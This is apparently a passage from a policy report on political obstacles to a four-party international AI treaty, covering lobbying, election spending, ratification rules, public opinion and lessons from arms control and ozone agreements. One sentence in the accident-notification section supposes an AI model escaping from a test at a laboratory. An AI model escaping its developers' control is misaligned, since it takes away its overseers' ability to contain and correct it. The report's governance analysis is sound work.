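Some companies accept safety promises as long as they stay voluntary. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice but joined Google, OpenAI and xAI in the White House accord of September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the accord binding, which would show how many signatories would accept the same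 promises as law.

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. These employees would gain from a treaty that let their employers slow down without losing to competitors. Independent testing organisations would also gain, since a duty to test would create demand for their work.

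### What the lobbying records show

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government, so their statements can be compared with their spending. The watchdog group POGO found in its investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

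The newer companies are catching up with the older ones in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was spending more than Nvidia by the second quarter.

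These sums are small beside the $5.33 billion of federal lobbying that all organisations reported for 2025, a total from LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would spend about $30 million a year:

$30 million ÷ $5,330 million ≈ 0.6%

Press figures can overstate the spending. CBS News put Nvidia's lobbying at $10.5 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that the company's own team had reported $4.97 million for 2025, and could not trace $3.7 million of the CBS total in the filings. Payments to outside lobbying firms are easy to count twice. LegiList explains that a company's own figure should already include them, but the firms also report them as fees.

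The records have a more basic limit as evidence about a treaty, because a company has to name the bills and subjects it lobbied on but not which side it took. The spending total includes money from Anthropic, which lobbies for some regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

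### Investors and election money

Investors would lose most from a cap on training, because they have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep growing. Some of them have spent heavily on elections through *super PACs*, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), these groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. That is more than twice the roughly $37 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

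The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections, while Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

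The two networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. They spent more than $20 million for and against him in the Democratic primary. Bores lost, but to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

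The spending was mainly about state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026) describes an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. The spending is weak evidence that the same donors would oppose every treaty, and some might even welcome a mild one. Mulligan explains that treaties that courts can apply directly rank above state law, as does any federal law that Congress passes to carry out a treaty. A mild agreement could therefore give Leading the Future the national rulebook it wants, and some supporters of California's stricter law might then vote against it.

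### The Pentagon and the security agencies

The American armed forces would resist limits on autonomous weapons and inspections of their computers. Since 2012 Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not rule out weapons that pick targets without a person approving each attack. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its budget for 2026. It has no vote on a treaty, but senators consult military leaders, and few would ignore a warning that a clause endangered American troops.

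Exempting military models, as in the compromise scope clause described earlier, would remove much of this opposition, but it would not satisfy people who see all of AI as a contest with China. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the administration was right that America must win the AI race, and warned about chip smuggling and loopholes in the export controls.

Other security specialists see an advantage in talking. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her calling dialogue "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". Her argument supports the SI Dialogue, but not necessarily duties that would bind the United States as well.

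### The European Union

The EU has already approved one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention. The Commission proposed ratification on 3 June 2025. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and the member states' governments adopted the final decision on 21 April. The EU ratified on 15 May, just over eleven months after the proposal.

The EU was able to act quickly partly because of the legal basis it used. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) rests on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which concerns the single market. Under that article, governments decide by *qualified majority*, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU could also act without separate ratification by each member state because the AI Act already "fully harmonises"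 the relevant rules, in the words of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

The convention also placed almost no new burden on European companies. Under the draft decision published on EU Monitor, the EU would apply it only through the AI Act and other existing law. A four-party treaty that covered models used only inside a company, or shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, would require changes to the AI Act, which would reopen old arguments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral. Blocking a decision in the Council takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of that population, so they would need only one ally.

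A treaty that touched on defence would be harder to approve. The EU either shares power over defence with its member states or lacks it, so all 27 would have to ratify the treaty under their own constitutions, and one refusal could hold it up. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia delayed the EU's trade agreement with Canada by refusing its consent. The member states that kept national security out of the AI Act would probably insist on keeping it out of a treaty, which would also make approval easier.

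European companies have mostly asked for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which gave them part of what they wanted. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used the EU's transparency register to calculate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying. Much of that money comes from American companies, and the total covers lobbying on every digital law.

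These firms would gain from a treaty that put American and Chinese rivals under rules similar to the EU's. In November, European leaders met both Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who warns about the technology's dangers, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026).

### China

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. It has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. A 1990 law requires its approval for several kinds of treaties, including those that conflict with Chinese law and those whose terms require ratification. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself.

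In practice the Communist Party's leaders decide beforehand, so the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress is very unlikely to vote against them. The leaders can also sign a treaty and put off ratifying it indefinitely. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has still not ratified it.

Negotiators would have the least influence over the Chinese Communist Party's interest in controlling information. Its censors would oppose a clause that let foreigners decide which chatbots were safe or required officials to disclose accidents publicly. Negotiators could avoid most of this conflict by keeping warnings confidential and limiting the agreement to a fixed list of dangers. The Chinese army would object to inspections for the same reasons as the Pentagon, and it has less need to explain itself in public.

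Chinese AI companies want chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money, and a Tencent executive made a similar complaint in 2025, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Liang has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. If that were still true, an equal cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would be unequal in effect. A Chinese developer could train only as good a model as an American one could with:

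10²⁶ ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ ÷ 2 = 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Brookings describes how Chinese laboratories have responded to the shortage by making their models more efficient, which may have narrowed this gap since.

American chip controls protect Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei from competition with Nvidia's best products in China, so a treaty that lifted the controls would help DeepSeek but hurt Huawei. Developers who publish open-weight models would oppose limits on releasing them. But China has no public register of lobbying, and a company that disagreed with the leadership would be unlikely to say so, though executives can safely complain about chips because those complaints blame Washington.

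### India

India's cabinet can conclude a treaty without a vote in Parliament. But Parliament must pass a law to carry out the treaty if it changes Indian law or the rights of citizens, as a duty on private developers would. Article 253 of the constitution lets Parliament pass laws to carry out treaties even on subjects that normally belong to the states.

A government can still put itself at risk by signing. In 2008 the Indian government lost its left-wing allies over a nuclear agreement with the United States and survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. Some opponents feared American control over Indian policy.

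Many Indians also remember being refused technology. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, other governments formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. In the 1980s Washington refused to sell India one of its fastest supercomputers, and India built its own. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. *The true meaning of sovereign AI power*, a 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, describes AI governance as "a contest over access". A treaty that limited Indian training runs while the US and China kept their strongest models would look to many Indians like another refusal.

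India's large IT services companies, which employ millions of people, have more to gain. They build on other companies' models and sell to clients abroad, so they would benefit from steady access to those models and from tests accepted in several markets. Start-ups that train their own models would oppose a low compute threshold but would lose little from one at 10²⁶ FLOP. The armed forces would want the same exemption as those of the United States and China. In December 2023 India was one of only four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Indian companies, like Chinese ones, do not have to disclose what they spend on lobbying.

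### Public opinion

Pollsters have often asked people whether they want AI regulated, but rarely whether they want their country to sign a treaty. The closest large survey on the treaty question comes from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which questioned about 48,000 people in 47 countries, including the United States, China and India, between November 2024 and January 2025. About three-quarters thought international laws on AI were needed. The question did not mention giving up a lead or admitting inspectors, so respondents could agree without considering those concessions.

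American polls come closer to the real choice. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The rules were chosen by 80% and speed by 9%. The question did not mention China, and mentioning it might have changed the result. In the poll mentioned earlier, which covered 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, the 64% who opposed superintelligence included both people who wanted to wait for proof of safety and people who never wanted it. The poll's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on AI.

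Both American polls predate the Hugging Face break-in. More recently, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, Stan reports. But they were voting on local projects, and many probably cared more about electricity bills than about superintelligence.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in the first half of 2025, 89% of Indians trusted India to regulate AI effectively, while only 44% of Americans trusted the United States to do so. Across all 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. An agreement that relied on Chinese test reports could therefore be hard to defend to voters elsewhere.

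In a Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 people in the EU in spring 2024, 84% thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This is weak evidence of their views on frontier models.

The evidence from China is the least reliable. In an Ipsos survey in spring 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and wealthy than the country's population as a whole. People there may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Pew's survey did not include China.

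### The obstacles in order

The ranking runs from those who could block an agreement alone to those who could only persuade others.

1. **The American president, the Chinese leadership and the Indian cabinet.** Each can refuse to sign, and no court or legislature can make them. Trump's opposition to global rules is the most immediate obstacle.
2. **Thirty-four American senators.** They can defeat a treaty, but not an executive agreement or a political commitment.
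3. **EU governments and the European Parliament.** A blocking minority of states or a majority in Parliament can stop a treaty limited to civilian AI. If the treaty extends to defence, a single member state can hold it up.
4. **The House of Representatives and the Indian Parliament.** Neither votes on the treaty itself, but by refusing to pass the necessary laws they could leave its duties on companies without effect.
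5. **The armed forces and security agencies.** They advise the people who decide and would probably settle for an exemption.
6. **AI developers, chipmakers and investors.** They have no vote and disagree with one another. They are strongest on single clauses, above all those on chips and training limits, where a few changed words could protect them.
7. **The public.** Most people surveyed favour some regulation, so voters are more likely to help a treaty than to block one. They would matter most in the United States, if enough of them judged senators by how they voted on it.

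## What agreements on weapons, accidents and hacking show

Governments have faced most of these obstacles before. Since the 1960s, the United States, China, India and the EU's member states have signed, rejected or left several agreements on dangerous technology, each of which resembles part of an AI agreement.

| Agreement | US | EU | China | India | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | All member states | Since 1992 | No | International inspectors |
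| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | All member states | Since 1984 | Yes | None |
| Nuclear accident notification, 1986 | Yes | Nearly all member states, and Euratom | Yes | Yes | None |
| INF Treaty on missiles, 1987 | Until 2019 | No, but some states hosted inspections | No | No | Inspectors from the other party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | All member states | Yes | Yes | International inspectors |
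| Promise on commercial hacking, 2015 | Yes | Through the G20 | Yes | Through the G20 | None |

### Warnings after a nuclear accident

The closest model for a duty to report AI incidents is the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which came out of the Chernobyl disaster. A Soviet reactor exploded there early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later.

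They could move quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting cross-border accidents the year before, which gave negotiators a text to start from. The convention also needed the consent of only three countries to take effect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs by signing on the first day, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry on the convention. China ratified in 1987, and India and the United States in 1988. Euratom, a nuclear energy community with the same members as the EU, joined in 2006. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the convention lists 136 parties.

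After a nuclear accident, a government must "forthwith notify", directly or through the IAEA, every country that the radiation may physically affect. It must then share what it knows about the cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather and the likely spread. These duties also cover accidents at private companies, and each party must keep a contact point that others can reach at any hour. In return, each government gets the same warnings from the others. The convention provides for no inspections and sets no penalties. China, India and the United States have all opted out of its binding procedures for settling disputes.

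An AI treaty could copy most of this. The contact points and the rule on private companies would fill two gaps in the US-China incident channel. "Forthwith" is vague, but a fixed deadline can allow too much delay. The Soviet announcement came about 68 hours after the explosion, so it would have met the 72-hour deadline that the GCSP essay suggests for AI incidents.

The convention does not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons. India said this omission left it with "serious and inherent defects", but ratified it because the five recognised nuclear powers had promised to report such accidents voluntarily. India might accept a military exemption in an AI treaty in return for a similar promise. Italy and Saudi Arabia objected that the convention let a government keep quiet about an accident whose effects stayed within its borders. That gap would matter more for AI, because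 a model that escapes from a test in one laboratory may do the same in another.

Regulators voluntarily report some smaller nuclear incidents. In November 2026, Mexico's regulator reported a theft of medical isotopes on an IAEA website three days after it happened. These reports use a common severity scale from 0 to 7, but governments have not agreed on one for AI.

The convention can do little when no country admits to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. A French institute traced it to a probable accident in Russia or Kazakhstan in late September, but neither country had acknowledged one by 10 November, according to the environmental group Bellona (2017). ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by European nuclear regulators, places the source between the Volga and the Urals. A commission set up by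 a Russian institute reached no joint conclusion, and the regulators' request to take measurements on site "did not receive a positive answer".

Even if the source was in Russia, the country may not have broken the convention, because the duty applies only to releases that could affect radiological safety in another country, and the amounts detected were small. An AI treaty would need a more precise trigger. Compliance would also be harder to check. Scientists can combine radiation readings with weather data to work out roughly where a cloud came from, but investigators have no equally reliable way to trace an AI agent.

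The international network that monitors for nuclear tests could help with such disputes, but its legal basis is incomplete. After an explosion at a Russian naval test site in 2019, a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing data from Russia's monitoring stations was "entirely voluntary". ABC News reported that the network's spokesperson agreed, partly because the nuclear test ban treaty is not fully in force. The treaty still needed ratification by eight countries, including the United States, China and India.

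### The hotline and missile inspections

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. Neither gave up weapons or admitted inspectors. Operators tested the link every hour. The leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when each wanted to avoid alarming the other with its naval movements.

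A hotline for AI incidents would work only if both sides answered it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular tests would at least show early on whether both sides were staffing the line.

Inspections came much later. The Soviet Union had deployed new medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, and NATO had responded with American ones. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and bases, and each sent inspectors to check the lists and watch the destruction. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

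Western European governments that hosted American missiles let Soviet inspectors in. This is a useful precedent for AI, since American companies have data centres in many countries. But it is harder to verify that a model has been deleted than that a missile has been destroyed, because the developer may have kept a copy. Another difference is that the superpowers owned their missiles, whereas private companies own most AI data centres.

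Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same weapons. A US-China limit on AI training could fail for a similar reason if developers elsewhere caught up. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

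### Chemical weapons

Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s, against Iran and its own Kurdish population, made talks on a chemical weapons ban more urgent. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Its rules are the same for every member. Each member promises "never under any circumstances" to make, keep or use the weapons. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, publishes this wording as part of Indian law. Members must also destroy existing stocks, open chemical plants to inspectors and restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

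American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it would subject them to foreign inspections. They had helped negotiators design inspections that protected trade secrets, and they would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than it needed, and attached 28 conditions. One forbids inspectors to send chemical samples abroad for analysis. Senators might attach a similar condition to an AI treaty, forbidding inspectors to send model weights abroad.

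The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. It visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that members had declared, or roughly 40% in 17 years. These routine inspections check whether a declaration is accurate and are not designed to find a secret factory.

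For that purpose, any member can demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused country may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty but cannot refuse the inspection. This right is much stronger than the one in the draft superintelligence treaty, whose council would have to approve each urgent inspection by consensus.

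No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW held a trial inspection in the United States in the summer of 2001, and Washington spent years accusing Iran of violations without requesting a real one. A government that asks for an inspection may have to reveal secret intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused country looks innocent. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one before it bombed Syrian sites in April 2018. An AI treaty could avoid some of this reluctance by having inspectors choose a few undeclared sites to visit each year, without any government having to make an accusation.

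Syria is also the convention's clearest failure. It joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept some of its programme. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organisation's secretariat had formally accused a member of using such weapons. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after the attacks.

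Most declared stocks are nevertheless gone. Members had until 2007 to destroy them, or until 2012 at the latest with an extension. India finished in 2009, Russia in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Other governments tolerated the American delay partly because inspectors could see that the work was continuing.

The chemical industry's support may be the hardest part to repeat with AI. Poison gas was not an important product for chemical companies, so they could accept a ban and keep nearly all their business. Frontier models, however, are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic. Requiring these two companies to test their models would resemble the routine inspections that chemical companies accepted, but limiting training would restrict what they sell.

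### Biological weapons

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, after military advisers came to doubt their usefulness. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Members agree not to develop, make or stockpile the weapons, but the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused has a veto if it is a permanent member.

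The Soviet Union helped to draft the ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russia's president admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

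Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. American drug companies had also resisted routine visits, unlike chemical manufacturers a few years earlier.

The American objection was partly reasonable, because a weapons laboratory can closely resemble a vaccine laboratory, and its staff can remove the evidence in days. A frontier training run is much easier to find than such a laboratory. Use of a dangerous model is harder to detect, because it may need only a few machines that also do legitimate work. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would probably have to rely on informants, as the discovery of the Soviet programme did.

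In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce this older treaty with an AI verification system. But the United States already accepts the treaty's ban, so his offer is weak evidence that it would accept inspections under a new AI treaty.

### Nuclear weapons and India's exception

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China tested its first bomb the next year. The United States and the Soviet Union then led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

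The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. They promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. India considered this division discriminatory and never signed.

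IAEA inspectors track nuclear material, much as inspectors under an AI treaty might track chips. At first they mainly checked material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection. Many countries have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

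The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, exempted India from its main restriction in 2008 at the request of the United States. India agreed to open most of its reactors to inspection and repeated its promise not to test, but it kept its weapons and still did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group decides by consensus, so the exemption needed China's consent. China has since blocked India from joining the group.

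Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country to their AI treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with about 190 members, partly supports this, but India is an important exception. Its refusal to sign restricted its nuclear trade for 34 years, but it then regained most of that trade on better terms than members without weapons had received. That experience might encourage India to hold out again.

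Dividing countries by a fixed date also works better for nuclear weapons than for AI models. By 1967 five countries had tested a nuclear weapon, and developing one took years. A treaty that divided countries by the AI models they had on a particular day could be out of date within months. Inspectors would also find it harder to tell civilian from military use, because a company and an army can use the same AI model, whereas the uranium fuel in most power stations is not enriched enough to make a bomb.

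### The promise on commercial hacking

By 2015 American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing business secrets. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 and was preparing sanctions when Xi visited Washington in September 2015. He and President Obama promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. They also agreed on regular talks between ministers and a hotline. Two months later the G20, including the EU and India, endorsed the same principle.

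This was a political commitment, and nobody was assigned to check it. The best-known data came from FireEye, an American security company, which counted more than 60 active break-ins by suspected Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the promise. The American charges, or Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, may explain much of the decline. FireEye also saw only part of the world's networks, and more skilful hackers would have been harder to detect.

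The improvement did not last, according to Washington. In late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was violating the promise, and U.S. prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over thefts from companies in about a dozen countries. China denied the accusations. The episode suggests that a promise backed by a credible threat of sanctions can reinforce a change already under way, but the data can't show how much the promise contributed.

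The wording of the 2015 US-China agreement on hacking would do little to protect AI models. It banned only theft meant to help companies and left both countries free to spy for national security. The weights of a frontier model are useful to both an army and a business, so a government that stole them could claim a military purpose. An agreement to protect models would have to ban stealing them for any purpose, which intelligence agencies in both countries would probably oppose.

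### Autonomous weapons

The newest case is the unfinished talks on weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, decided in 2013 to hold these talks. The United States, China, India and the EU's member states all belong to the treaty. Campaigners wanted rules before such weapons became common, and no single disaster prompted the talks.

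In 2023 members asked a group of experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and over 70 did a year later. During the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 countries supported a binding agreement.

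Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on such rules. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision, to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Some formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. All 128 parties decide by consensus, so the growing majority could not outvote the opponents.

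The American position in Geneva fits US talks with China. A day earlier, Bessent had described an understanding with Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions. The administration seems willing to state that principle with one rival but not to accept a treaty that enforces it. An AI agreement that needed everyone's consent would probably be similarly cautious.

Some observers want to leave the consensus process and negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this to ban landmines outright in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the United States, China and India have joined neither treaty. Five EU members near Russia, including Poland and Finland, left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared an invasion. Countries that joined a strict AI treaty might also leave it if they felt threatened.

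### What the successful agreements have in common

The chemical ban, the missile treaty and, with important exceptions, the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed what governments did. In each case the United States and the Soviet Union wanted an agreement before most other countries joined. They signed a bilateral accord on destroying chemical weapons in June 1990, and the worldwide convention followed less than three years later. This supports starting an AI agreement with the United States and China. But both superpowers also backed the biological weapons ban, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it.

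Scher and Thiergart argue that effective verification can bring about agreements as well as protect them. Negotiators have also shaped treaties around what they could check. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, so they banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An AI agreement could similarly cover large training runs and released models first, and add small or secret ones once inspectors had better methods.

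The successful treaties also required the strongest powers to give up relatively little. These powers kept their long-range nuclear weapons when they gave up medium-range missiles, and most chemical weapons had limited value to armies that had nuclear ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their nuclear weapons. A duty to warn other countries about AI accidents would also require the strongest powers to give up relatively little, unlike a cap on training.

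### The agreements that were never made

These cases are a biased sample, because governments tend to sign agreements only when a deal is possible. Suppose they tried to negotiate 20 agreements, signed five and kept four. The success rate would look very different depending on where the count started:

- among signed agreements: 4 ÷ 5 = 80%
- among all attempts: 4 ÷ 20 = 20%

The failed attempts at arms control may be closer to the AI case than the successful ones. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, while other countries would have had to stop developing bombs before they had any. The Soviet Union rejected these terms and tested its first bomb in 1949. China could likewise object to an AI agreement that preserved the American lead.

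Governments also tend to promise what they already plan to do. Nixon had given up biological weapons before the ban, Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, and Chinese hacking was already falling before Xi's promise. Someone who simply counted the agreements that members obeyed would credit the agreements with all of these changes.

The bias affects estimates of how likely an agreement is more than lessons about how to design one. Nobody can calculate the odds of a four-party AI treaty from a list of existing treaties, but the Soviet germ weapons programme is good evidence that a government can sign a ban that has no inspections and break it for years. The failed talks of 1946 do not prove that AI talks would fail, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial nuclear test ban 17 years later.

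## What civil agreements on technology, trade and the environment show

An AI agreement would mainly regulate private companies whose products people want to keep using, whereas arms control treaties mostly restrict what governments do with their own weapons. Governments have some experience of regulating companies through agreements on the ozone layer, aviation, trade and cybercrime, which rely less on inspectors than on market access, financial help and deadlines that vary by country. The table gives the years in which the United States, the European Union, China and India joined these agreements.

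| Agreement | US | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on aviation, 1944 | 1946 | Member states only | 1974 | 1947 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1988 | 1988 | 1991 | 1992 |
| Information Technology Agreement, 1996 | 1996 | 1996 | 2003 | 1997 |
| Its expansion, 2015 | 2015 | 2015 | 2015 | No |
| Budapest Convention on cybercrime, 2001 | 2007 | All member states except Ireland | No | No |
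| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | 2022 | 2018 | 2021 | 2021 |
| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | Not signed | Signed 2025 | Signed 2025 | Signed 2026 |

### The Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans used to contain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on these chemicals. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

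The Montreal Protocol's trade rules put pressure on countries that had not joined. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-member could still trade if a meeting of the members found that it obeyed the limits and had reported its data, so a country could avoid the penalty without signing. The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The import rule that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would face the same difficulty.

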